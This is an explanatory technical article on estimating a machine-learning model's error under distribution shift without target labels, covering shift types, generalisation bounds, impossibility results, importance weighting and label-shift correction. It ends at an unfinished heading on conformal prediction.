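# Predicting the Performance of Highly Expressive Models under Distribution Shift

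## What does it mean to predict performance under distribution shift?

Predicting performance under distribution shift means estimating how often a trained machine-learning model will make mistakes on data that differ from the data it was trained and tested on. For example, a hospital may buy an image classifier that was tested on scans from other hospitals, or a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings may be used in a noisy car. Both models have test scores, but those scores measure performance on the old data. The new data usually come without labels (the correct answers), because labelling takes experts, time and money. What can be concluded about the error rate without labels depends heavily on the assumptions one is willing to make. Other names for the problem include out-of-distribution performance prediction, unsupervised accuracy estimation and unsupervised risk estimation.

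### Distributions, risk and the kinds of shift

A supervised model f takes an input x, such as an image, and predicts its label y, such as "cat". The training data and the ordinary held-out test data come from the source distribution P(x, y). People then use the model on data from a target distribution Q(x, y), and distribution shift means any difference between P and Q. A loss function measures the error in each prediction. The model's risk on P is its expected loss, R(f, P) = E[loss(f(x), y)], averaged over pairs (x, y) from P, and its risk on Q is defined the same way. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Predicting performance under shift means learning something about R(f, Q) from labelled examples from P and, usually, unlabelled inputs from Q.

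A joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x)·p(y|x) = p(y)·p(x|y), and each standard type of shift changes one factor. The examples follow *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning.

- Covariate shift: the inputs' distribution changes, while the label's distribution given the input stays the same. A cat-and-dog classifier learns from photographs and then meets cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat.
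- Label shift: the frequencies of the labels change, while the inputs within each label look as they did before. A disease becomes more common, but it causes the same symptoms in the people who have it.
- Concept shift: the label's distribution given the input changes. Americans call the same fizzy drink by different names in different parts of the country.

Shifts in practice can be extreme. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used university students as the healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, but they also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and drinking, so a high test score was no evidence of how well it would work on real patients. The book classes this as covariate shift, probably too extreme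 for the usual methods to correct.

Part of the problem in the startup's case was support, the set of inputs that a distribution can produce. Blood samples from healthy older men were outside the support of the startup's data, or close to its edge. Collecting more source data will show how the label depends on the input within the source's support, but it will never provide examples from outside it.

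A highly expressive family is a set of models flexible enough to fit almost any relation between inputs and labels. Deep neural networks are the usual example. Kernel machines, which predict from the similarity between a new input and the training examples, are another. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which successful network designs memorised entirely random labels. A family is well-specified if it contains the true relation between inputs and labels. A family can be well-specified without being highly expressive. For example, the family of straight lines has almost no flexibility, but it is well-specified whenever the true relation is a straight line.

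### Why a held-out test works, and where it stops working

Machine learning turns on "one simple trick", in the words of Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*: developers split their data, train on one part and test on the other. The trick has a short proof. Fix the model, take n fresh labelled examples from P, and write 1 for each mistake and 0 for each right answer. Every entry has the same expected value, R(f, P), so the measured error is the average of n independent draws around the true error. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray. In the two-sided form that Davenport and Romberg (2017) give in their lecture notes,

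Pr(|measured error − R(f, P)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

For n = 10,000 and a failure probability of 5%, solving for ε gives √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. The measured error therefore lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true source error with 95% probability. Halving that margin takes four times as many examples.

The formula does not depend on the model, so a network with a billion parameters that has memorised its training set gets the same guarantee as a straight line. This matters for expressive families because guarantees based on training error do depend on flexibility, and for deep networks they may require trillions of examples, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*. For the held-out guarantee, developers need only fix the model before they look at the test data and draw that data from the distribution they care about. Researchers break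 the first condition if they keep choosing models by their score on one test set, but a fresh test set restores it.

Distribution shift breaks the second condition. Hoeffding's inequality ties the measured error to R(f, P); the step that fails is putting R(f, Q) in its place. The total gap is at most the sum of two parts:

|measured error − R(f, Q)| ≤ |measured error − R(f, P)| + |R(f, P) − R(f, Q)|.

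With ten thousand examples, the first part is below 1.4 points. The second part does not depend on n, so another million source examples would only narrow the interval around the source error, not the target error. Suppose a classifier errs on 2% of scans from new machines and 30% of scans from old ones. If 90% of source scans come from new machines, the held-out test will show an error of about 4.8%. At a clinic where half the scans come from old machines, the error will be 16%. The test measured the source error accurately, but the clinic's error is higher because more of its scans come from old machines, even though the model and the correct answer for each scan are unchanged.

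With enough labels from the target, we could estimate the model's performance on Q directly, because the inequality also holds for a labelled sample from Q. But 100 labels leave a margin of almost 14 points either way. Research on performance prediction is for people who cannot afford to label 10,000 examples, or who have to decide before any labels exist.

### Ranking, estimating, bounding

"Predicting performance" covers three tasks, and a method can do well at one of them while failing at another.

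A ranking method only has to put items in the right order. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two versions of the wider prediction problem, which are following one model across many unlabelled datasets and comparing many models on one unlabelled dataset. For ranking in either version, the score can be in any units, provided it rises with accuracy. The usual measure of success is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's predicted and true rank and n is the number of items. It runs from 1 for the correct order to −1 for the exact reverse. Scores of 90, 80 and 70 for models whose true accuracies are 60%, 50% and 40% give a ρ of 1, even though each score is 30 percentage points too high as an estimate of accuracy.

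How good a predictor looks depends on the measure. Many papers report R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line fit to the scores explains. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for performance prediction, shows a case with an R² of 0.912 but a rank correlation of only 0.475, because a few very poor models dominated the fit. In another case, R² was 0.881 but the rank correlation was −0.911, meaning the order was nearly reversed.

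A point estimate is a single predicted value for the target error, with no guarantee. It is reliable only if the gap between predicted and true error stays small on every kind of shift the model is likely to encounter. A low average gap over many mild shifts is weak evidence of reliability, since users most need the estimate when the error has risen sharply.

An error bound is a value that the target error will not exceed, with a stated probability and under stated assumptions. A reliable 95% bound fails at most one time in twenty when its assumptions hold. Much of the debate about bounds is therefore about whether anyone can check those assumptions. A bound must also be tight enough to be useful, because a bound of 100% always holds but gives no information about the error.

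Whether someone needs a ranking, an estimate or a guarantee depends on the decision. A ranking is enough to pick the best of five models, but deciding whether that model is good enough to use requires an estimate of its performance. If a mistake could kill someone, an estimate without a guarantee is weak support for using the model.

### Neighbouring problems

Out-of-distribution detection tests whether a single input comes from outside the source distribution. People often use it to find a model's errors, but a model can succeed on unusual inputs and fail on ordinary ones. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, where the application is finding the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Very good detection results can therefore give a false impression of safety, as Guérin, Delmas and colleagues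 (2022) had already argued in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*.

Detectors that rely on a classifier's own features or confidence can also fail because the classifier may not have learned what distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from its training classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier, which may be confident about a picture of an airplane if the picture happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs. They also trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and used distances between its internal features to pick out dogs. The detector scored 0.537, where guessing scores 0.5, because the network had never needed to learn what separates dogs from cats.

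Predicting performance is in one respect easier than predicting errors on individual inputs. The goal is to estimate an average over a distribution, so a method can be wrong about many inputs and still get the error rate right if its mistakes cancel.

Performance prediction estimates a fixed model's error on the target distribution, whereas robustness research tries to reduce that error. A forecast of 60% error is therefore a success if it is correct, even though the model performs badly. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu et al., 2024) argues that prediction deserves more effort than it gets, because no training method has brought large improvements across all kinds of shift. If a model cannot work everywhere, its users can still find out where it works, and use another model or hand the task to a person elsewhere.

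### The question as Amodei and colleagues put it in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda on accidents with AI systems, clearly states the idea that highly expressive model families might make performance under distribution shift predictable. Its seventh section deals with changes of distribution. Amodei, Olah and colleagues had seen speech recognisers trained on clean speech do very badly on noisy speech while remaining highly confident in their mistakes. They assume plenty of labelled data at training time and little or none afterwards, and want a model that often does well on the new distribution and "knows when it is performing badly".

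The argument starts from covariate shift, where the input distribution changes but source and target share one true p(y|x). One known remedy gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target, but its variance is very large or even infinite unless the two distributions are close. The alternative is to use a well-specified model family, meaning one that contains the true p(y|x). That model is the best available predictor at every input, so it is also the best on average under both distributions, however often each input occurs.

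When a model class is misspecified, the best model in it can depend on the input distribution. Suppose the truth is y = x², with source inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and target inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2. The straight line with the lowest squared error is y = x − 1/6 on the source and y = 3x − 13/6 on the target. At x = 2, the source line predicts 1.83, but the true value is 4. If the model class is quadratic curves instead, y = x² is the best fit on both intervals, so someone who has found it from source data needs no target data.

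If we know the true p(y|x), we can compute a model's expected target error from unlabelled target inputs. For each input, we add up the probabilities of every answer other than the model's own, then average these sums over the inputs. The only remaining difficulty is what the paper calls finite-sample variance, which arises because a finite training set determines p(y|x) imperfectly.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) later proved a precise result of this kind in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. In the well-specified case, maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, needs no target data or reweighting. Its extra loss on the target, compared with the true model, shrinks in proportion to Tr(I(Q)·I(P)⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of source examples, Tr is the trace of a matrix, and I(P) and I(Q)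 are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely data from each distribution determine the parameters. The trace is large when predictions on target inputs depend on parameters that the source data determine poorly. No other method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. However, the main theorem assumes a fixed number of parameters and a training loss with a single local minimum, which deep networks do not have. In the misspecified case, plain maximum likelihood is no longer the best choice.

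Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that real model families are often misspecified. They suggest overcoming this with highly expressive families, namely the function spaces behind kernel machines, sufficiently large neural networks, or even Turing machines, which together cover every possible computer program. Ge and colleagues similarly call problems with very large models "approximately" well-specified. Variance remains a problem, and for neural networks Amodei and colleagues propose looking into the bootstrap. The bootstrap draws many new training sets from the original one, with replacement, and fits a model to each. The spread among the fitted models indicates how much the result depends on the particular sample. Amodei and colleagues left open whether this could estimate out-of-sample performance in practice, and warned that local minima and a lack of curvature in the loss might invalidate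 it. Later researchers mostly turned to a simpler related method, an ensemble of networks trained from different random starting points.

Amodei and colleagues call the covariate shift assumption very strong and untestable, because comparing p(y|x) on the two distributions requires target labels, which are missing. In an extreme example from Dive into Deep Learning, the input images stay the same but the "cat" and "dog" labels are swapped. No number of unlabelled images would reveal the change, and impossibility theorems extend the point to less contrived shifts. A system that relies on the assumption can therefore fail silently, which Amodei and colleagues consider especially troubling for safety.

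Making a family more expressive does not guarantee that it is well specified. Even if the family consists of all Turing machines, a finite amount of data only allows learning among machines up to a certain description length. If the machine that describes nature is longer than that, the learner is back in the misspecified case, and nature might not be describable by a Turing machine at all. Even when the family contains the right model, training still has to find it. The more relations a family can fit, the more of its members agree on every source example but disagree elsewhere, and a network that can memorise random labels can fit the source examples in many such ways. More expressive families therefore reduce error from misspecification but increase uncertainty about which member is right, and the data do little to reduce that uncertainty outside the source's support.

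Partly for these reasons, the paper also looks at methods that assume less. One of them, unsupervised risk estimation, models only the distribution of the model's errors. It could in principle handle very large shifts, because where the model can't predict accurately, the method only has to estimate a high risk.

Among its proposed experiments, the section includes a broader goal of building models that can consistently estimate or bound their performance on novel distributions. It argues that if a single methodology could do this across a wide variety of tasks, including speech, sentiment analysis and computer vision, that would inspire confidence in how it handles novel inputs. Nine years later, Yu and colleagues tested ten prediction methods on 29 target datasets and found none that worked on all of them. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026)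 still describes estimating accuracy without labels as "highly challenging", with methods that rely mainly on empirical heuristics.

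## Can error on new data be known without labels from it?

A model's error on unlabelled new data cannot be known without an assumption about how the target distribution differs from the source. More data will not remove the need for this assumption, because target distributions with different error rates can produce exactly the same unlabelled inputs.

### The same inputs, different error rates

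Suppose the only possible inputs are a and b, and they are equally common in the source. The label is 1 for 10% of the a's and 70% of the b's. A classifier predicts 0 on a and 1 on b, so its source error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20. We have no target labels, but we can count the target inputs, and 60% of them are a's.

Under covariate shift, the label frequencies for each input stay the same, so the classifier is still wrong on 10% of the a's and 30% of the b's. Its target error is therefore 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18.

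Under label shift, the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. In the source, a's make up 0.05/0.40 = 0.125 of the examples with label 1 and 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 of those with label 0. If q is the new frequency of label 1, then a's share of the target inputs is 0.125q + 0.75(1 − q). That share is 0.6, so q = 0.24, down from 0.40 in the source. The classifier errs on a's with label 1 and b's with label 0, so its target error is 0.24 × 0.125 + 0.76 × 0.25 = 0.22.

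| Type of shift | Label 1 among a's | Label 1 among b's | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 10% | 70% | 0.18 |
| Label shift | 5% | 52.5% | 0.22 |
| Concept shift, best case | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Concept shift, worst case | 100% | 0% | 1 |

All four rows produce the same unlabelled data, so we cannot tell from that data whether the classifier has become better or worse since the source test. A million more unlabelled inputs would only make our estimate of the 60% more precise. But labels for about 240 target b's would be enough, by Hoeffding's inequality, to tell covariate shift from label shift with 95% confidence.

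Suppose we know the source distribution P(x, y) and the target's input distribution Q(x) perfectly. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is then identifiable if and only if our assumptions about the shift leave just one possible Q(y|x).

Anyone who knows Q(y|x) can compute a classifier's error by averaging over the target inputs, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose that two candidates, Q₁(y|x) and Q₂(y|x), both fit everything we know but differ on some target inputs. We can build a classifier that predicts 0 where label 1 is more likely under Q₁ than under Q₂, and 1 where it is less likely. Wherever the candidates differ, this classifier is wrong more often under Q₁, so its overall error is also higher under Q₁. In the example, label 1 is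 more likely under covariate shift than under label shift on both inputs, so the classifier always predicts 0. Its error is 0.34 under covariate shift and 0.24 under label shift.

An estimation method receives the same data in both cases, so it returns the same estimate, which must be wrong in at least one of them. Therefore, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues also conclude that identifying a classifier's accuracy is in general as hard as identifying the best possible classifier, because both require Q(y|x).

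The theorem is about arbitrary classifiers, but for a particular classifier the candidates may happen to agree. Garg and colleagues give an example in which each label's inputs follow a bell curve of the same width, and state that covariate shift and label shift imply different errors for every classifier. This is slightly too strong, because if the two labels are equally common in the source and the classifier's cut-off lies halfway between the curves, its error is the same under both assumptions, by symmetry. An estimate for that classifier would be right under either shift, though concept shift could still make it wrong.

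A more expressive model does not help with this problem. In the example with a and b, we already know the source's p(y|x) exactly, which is the most that a perfectly flexible model could learn from unlimited source data. But we have no reason to believe that p(y|x) is the same on the target.

Two papers find the same limit in other settings. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) considers shifts that change inputs and labels together, and shows that if the two are independent in the source, label frequencies can change without affecting the inputs. A penalty makes the algorithm settle on one candidate, but provides no evidence that the candidate is right. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to include the true one with a chosen probability. Without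 target labels, these sets can be useful and keep this guarantee for every class only if Q(y|x) is restricted.

Data can sometimes refute such a restriction. In the example, label shift can only make a between 12.5% and 75% of the target inputs, so a share of 80% would rule out label shift. But any share is compatible with covariate shift, which is why Amodei and colleagues could call it untestable.

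### A bound that needs no exact answer

If we cannot determine the error, we might still limit how large it can be. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for two-label classification that does not assume covariate shift. For every classifier h in a family H,

R(h, Q) ≤ R(h, P) + ½·d(P, Q) + λ.

The first term on the right is the source error, which a held-out test measures.

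The quantity d is the HΔH-divergence (read "H delta H"). Take two members of the family, h and h′, and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest such difference over all pairs:

d(P, Q) = 2·sup |Pr_P[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_Q[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|.

Half of this divergence therefore lies between 0 and 1. It depends only on inputs, not labels. In practice, researchers approximate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. The fewer mistakes the classifier makes, the larger the estimated divergence.

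The last term, λ, is the smallest joint error, R(h′, P) + R(h′, Q), that any single hypothesis h′ in H can reach. If λ is large, no hypothesis in H does well on both distributions, and source data are a poor guide to the target. Measuring λ requires target labels.

To prove the bound, let h* be the member that attains λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so R(h, Q) is at most R(h*, Q) plus their disagreement on Q. By the definition of the divergence, that disagreement is at most ½·d(P, Q) larger than their disagreement on P. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most R(h, P) + R(h*, P). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

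We can calculate the bound for the example with inputs a and b, taking H to be all four possible classifiers. Half the divergence is 0.10, because a's share rose from 0.5 to 0.6. Under covariate shift, the best single hypothesis is the classifier we started with, so λ = 0.20 + 0.18 = 0.38. The bound is 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.38 = 0.68, although the true target error is 0.18. The calculation is also circular, because λ includes the target error we wanted to find.

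### Why a richer family makes the bound useless

Adding hypotheses to a family can only lower λ, because there are more candidates for the best single hypothesis, and can only raise the divergence, because more pairs might disagree. An example adapted from *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows both effects.

In one example, 1,000 points along a line are numbered from 0 to 999. The source inputs are the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target inputs are the even-numbered points. If the target labels are all 1, a classifier that always predicts 0 has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1.

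First let H contain only threshold rules, which predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Two such rules disagree on a stretch of neighbouring points, and every stretch contains nearly equal numbers of odd and even points, so half the divergence is only 0.002. But no threshold rule fits both distributions, and λ is 0.998. Now let H contain every possible function on the 1,000 points. One labels all the odd and even points correctly, so λ falls to 0. But two of them disagree on exactly the even points, so half the divergence rises to 1. The bound is 1 for both families.

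If the even points have label 0 instead, the classifier makes no mistakes on the target. The bound for threshold rules falls to 0.002, but the bound for the family of all functions is still 1. If the family is flexible enough, the bound is at its maximum whether the classifier is always right or always wrong on the target.

Finite samples make this worse. Two collections of photographs rarely share an image, so a network that can memorise random labels can also memorise which collection each photograph came from. The estimated divergence is then at its maximum even if both collections came from the same distribution.

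For this reason, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues assume that H has a finite VC dimension v, the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution and a failure probability of δ, they add 4√((2v·log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m) to the bound to cover sampling error. If v is one million, m must reach about 670 million before this term alone falls to 1. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) report in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* that v grows at least as fast as p·l·log(p/l) for common types of network with p parameters and l layers.

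Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 bounds of this general kind. None of the original papers had calculated its whole bound, and 22 of the bounds contained terms that nobody can estimate without target labels or further assumptions. They then calculated four bounds for networks that classified digits and chest X-rays, on tasks where covariate shift held and the source covered the target's inputs. In their standard form, all four bounds were above 1, so they gave no information even under these favourable conditions. Newer techniques made some of them informative.

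### What no method can do

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues showed that there is a limit for every algorithm, not only for this way of bounding the error. They considered learners that receive labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs and have to produce a classifier for the target. A small divergence and a small λ are together sufficient for success, but covariate shift cannot replace either of them. If we assume covariate shift and only one of these conditions, then for every learner and all sample sizes there is a labelling on which the learner's target error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

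The example of the odd and even points proves the case where λ need not be small. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no input occurs in both distributions and so no input's label frequencies can differ between them. The even points may all have label 0 or all have label 1, and the learner's data are the same either way. Whatever the learner predicts, its error rates under the two labellings add up to 1.

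In the case where the divergence is not small, the target inputs all lie in a narrow slice of the source's range, again on points that the source never produces. The slice contains so little of the source that some threshold rule does well on both distributions whichever way the target points are labeled, so λ is small. Reweighting the source examples to resemble the target does not reliably help. In a pair of similar tasks, it lowers the target error from 1 to nearly 0 in one and raises it from 0 to nearly 1 in the other.

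These theorems are about learning, but predicting performance is also impossible in the same examples. A classifier that always predicts 0 is wrong on either all of the even points or none of them, and the data don't show which.

Under covariate shift, the target error is identifiable if the source can produce every target input, so unlimited data would reveal it, but the amount needed may be impractical. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) proves that the number of samples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* (Urner, 2013) gives the result in detail. It assumes that every input is at least half as common in the source as in the target, and that the learner knows all target inputs share one label, so a single labelled target example would reveal that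 label. Without such an example, if there are N possible inputs, no algorithm can reliably succeed with fewer than about √(0.69·N) source and target samples combined.

The proof uses a source in which half of the N inputs have label 0 and half have label 1, with no pattern to the labels. The target inputs all come from one of the halves. To find out which, the learner needs a target input that also appears with its label in the source sample. As in the birthday paradox, where 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday, a match is unlikely until the samples approach √N in size. For black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, N is 2¹⁰⁰, so the learner would need more than 900 trillion examples. The same limit applies to estimating performance, because a classifier that always predicts 1 has an error of 0 on one half and 1 on the other, so estimating its error would identify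 the half the target came from.

In the hard cases, similar images can have unrelated labels, which seems unrealistic. Urner also considers labels that must vary smoothly. For inputs with k dimensions, (L + 1)^k then replaces N in the formula, where L limits how quickly the label can change. The necessary sample still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Useful guarantees need stronger restrictions on the labels, and a highly expressive family does not provide them because it can fit almost any relation.

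### Are real shifts as bad as the theorems allow?

A worst-case theorem shows that bad shifts exist, but not that they are common. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, compared the theory with results from about 12,000 image classifiers. They trained networks on some versions of a dataset, such as digits rotated by 30 to 75 degrees, and tested them on others. The bounds were loose mainly because the divergence was large. Measured λ was small, so in most cases one classifier could have done well on both source and target. The divergence is large when source and target are easy to tell apart, as photographs and cartoons are, but a network can still do well on both.

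The bounds also ranked target errors poorly. One version of the bound had a rank correlation of 0.496 with the true target error when λ was included, and only 0.136 without λ, which requires target labels to calculate. Two simpler measures that carry no guarantee did much better. Source error alone had a correlation of 0.712, and the average uncertainty of the network's predictions on target inputs had a correlation of 0.734.

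This supports the reply that typical shifts are much easier to handle than the worst case. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues themselves write that adaptation to new distributions clearly works in practice. Garg and colleagues' estimator, which uses the model's confidence, had an average error of roughly 1 to 7 percentage points on many standard benchmarks. But when familiar classes contained subpopulations that were missing from training, such as new breeds of dog, its average error was about 7 to 18 points. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like every other, must fail on some shifts.

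This reply justifies trusting a prediction only if its supporters specify what a typical shift is. One option is to replace the worst case with probabilities. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* starts from a prior over possible true classifiers, updates it on the source and target samples, and measures how uncertain the target labels remain. It proves that this uncertainty sets a lower limit on any learner's risk. The limit can be low when the prior favours simple relations, but it depends on that prior. In the example with a and b, someone who believes that covariate shift is 90% likely and label shift 10% likely would calculate an expected target error of 0.184. If both kinds of shift were equally likely to produce a target with 60% a's, the unlabelled data would not change those odds.

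The odds would have to come from experience with earlier shifts whose labels eventually arrived, or from knowledge of what caused the new shift. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues suggest that a good assumption should be precise enough to prove a guarantee and that an expert in the application should be able to judge it. They thought very few of the assumptions in use qualified. Two years later, in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David (2012) still listed the question of which assumptions make sense in practice as open.

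Success on benchmarks is evidence that a method will work on the next shift only if that shift resembles the ones in the benchmarks. Even then, the method may fail. If it had worked on 29 shifts, as many as ODP-Bench has, all drawn independently from the same population as the next one, its failure rate could still be nearly 10% at 95% confidence.

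## What can be estimated when the type of shift is known?

If we know the type of shift, we can often estimate a model's target error from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. The standard methods treat the model as a fixed function, so they don't require it to be well-specified. Measuring how the distribution has changed is the hard part, and can take far more data than an ordinary test of the model.

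### Covariate shift: reweighting the source errors

Because covariate shift leaves the model's error rate on each input unchanged, we can correct a source test by giving more weight to inputs that are more common in the target. The weight is the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p and q are the densities of the source and target inputs. If L(x) is the model's expected loss on input x, then

E_P[w(x)·L(x)] = ∫ p(x)·(q(x)/p(x))·L(x) dx = ∫ q(x)·L(x) dx = R(f, Q).

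This method is called importance weighting. In the earlier example, input a has weight 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and input b has weight 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The weighted error is 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.18, which matches the target error we calculated. The p(x) terms cancel only where p(x) is above zero, so the source's support must include the target's.

The weighted average is correct in expectation but can be very noisy. If the model's errors are unrelated to the weights, n weighted source examples give about as precise an estimate as n/E_P[w²] labelled target examples. The expected squared weight, E_P[w²], equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) calls this divergence the intrinsic price of the shift.

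Suppose the inputs have 100 independent features. In the source, each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and in the target every mean is 0.3 higher. For one feature, the expected squared weight is e^0.09, or about 1.09, so 10,000 labelled source examples would be worth about 9,100 labelled target examples. Because the features are independent, their expected squared weights multiply. For all 100 features the product is e^9, or about 8,100, so the same 10,000 source examples are worth roughly one target example.

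Together, the 100 small changes shift the average input by 3 standard deviations in one direction, so only about 1 in 740 source inputs lies as far out as the average target input. Researchers often estimate the effective sample size from the data with the formula (Σw)²/Σw². Here the estimate will usually be much too high, because most of the variance in the weights comes from inputs about 6 standard deviations out, which a sample of 10,000 almost never contains.

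A few large weights do not necessarily reduce the effective sample size much. In Pournaderi's example, the only change is that a subgroup grows from 0.05% of the source to 1% of the target. Its members have a weight of about 21, but the expected squared weight is only 1.2, so 10,000 source examples still have an effective sample size of more than 8,000.

### Estimating the weights

In practice, we have to estimate the density ratio w(x), for example by training a second classifier to tell target inputs from source inputs. If it gives input x a probability c(x) of coming from the target, the odds c(x)/(1 − c(x)) are proportional to w(x). A flexible classifier may separate the two samples almost perfectly, in which case most source examples get a weight near zero and a few get very large weights. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) had to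 limit one such classifier's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 because it sometimes returned exactly 1, which implies an infinite weight.

Meghrazi and Li (2026), in *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, measured how much damage estimated weights can do. They used a dataset of dry beans with 16 features and created the target by oversampling beans that were difficult for a classifier. The classifier's error was 8.7% on the source and much higher on the target. Because they had created the shift, they knew the true weights.

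| Source of the weights | Estimated error, milder shift (true error 27.4%) | Estimated error, stronger shift (true error 40.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| Second classifier using the features | 19.3% | 30.5% |
| The same classifier, calibrated | 15.3% | 27.7% |
| Second classifier using the model's scores | 31.6% | 40.0% |

Calibrating the second classifier made the weights more accurate on average but made the error estimate worse. The estimate depends only on the share of the total weight that falls on the model's mistakes, so better weights on the correctly classified beans do not help. It is therefore hard to tell from the usual quality measures whether the weights are good enough.

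Weights based on the model's scores (its outputs for all the classes) worked better partly because Meghrazi and Li had defined the shift through those scores. The approach fails if the model makes more mistakes on target inputs than on source inputs with the same scores, which happens when it stays confident about corrupted images. Meghrazi and Li tested the approach on photographs with added noise, blur and similar corruptions. When the corruption was mild enough for clean and corrupted images to overlap, the estimates for one network were off by 4.7 percentage points on average. When a second classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly, the true error averaged 77% and the estimates were off by 43 points. Garg and colleagues' confidence-based estimator did better on these photographs, but overstated the error on the difficult beans by 21 and 46 points.

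A common remedy for extreme weights is to cap them. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) shows that a cap of B removes E_P[max(w − B, 0)] of the total weight, and that we can estimate this amount from unlabelled data. In the example with 100 features, a cap of 100 reduces the expected squared weight from 8,100 to about 24. But it also removes 37% of the total weight, so the estimated error could be up to 37 percentage points too low.

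### Label shift: using the confusion matrix

Label shift is easier to measure because there are usually far fewer labels than possible inputs. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) describe a pneumonia classifier that normally flags 0.1% of patients but flags 5% in January. They ask whether the classifier is still accurate and how many patients really have pneumonia.

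Their method starts from the fact that a fixed classifier treats patients with the same symptoms in the same way. If the symptoms of each disease have not changed, neither have the classifier's rates of correct and incorrect answers within each label. We can measure these rates on labelled source data. Suppose the classifier flags 60% of patients with pneumonia and 0.04% of those without it, which is consistent with flagging 0.1% of all patients when 0.1% are ill. If q is the share of patients with pneumonia in January, then

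0.05 = 0.60q + 0.0004(1 − q),

which gives q = 8.3%. The classifier misses 40% of these patients and wrongly flags a few of the others, so its error has risen from 0.08% to about 3.3%. The true rate of pneumonia is higher than the 5% that the classifier flags because it misses so many cases.

With k labels, there are k equations. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry C_ij is the share of source examples with prediction i and true label j, and let μ be the vector of prediction frequencies on the target. The weights w_j = q(y = j)/p(y = j) then satisfy C·w = μ, so

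w = C⁻¹·μ.

The estimated target error is the sum of w_j·C_ij over all wrong predictions (i ≠ j). The same weights can correct the source test results of any other classifier.

The method requires label shift, source examples of every label that occurs in the target, and an invertible confusion matrix C. The classifier can be biased or badly calibrated, but if it cannot tell two labels apart, C has no inverse. Lipton and colleagues' bound on the squared error of the weights is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of C, and shrinks as the samples grow. A small σ magnifies sampling errors and can produce negative weights. The bound does not depend on the number of input features, so label shift avoids the problem that ruined the weights in the example with 100 features. When σ is small, one can add a penalty that keeps the weights close to 1, or use maximum likelihood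 instead of inverting the matrix, as *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes.

### Conformal prediction: guaranteed coverage

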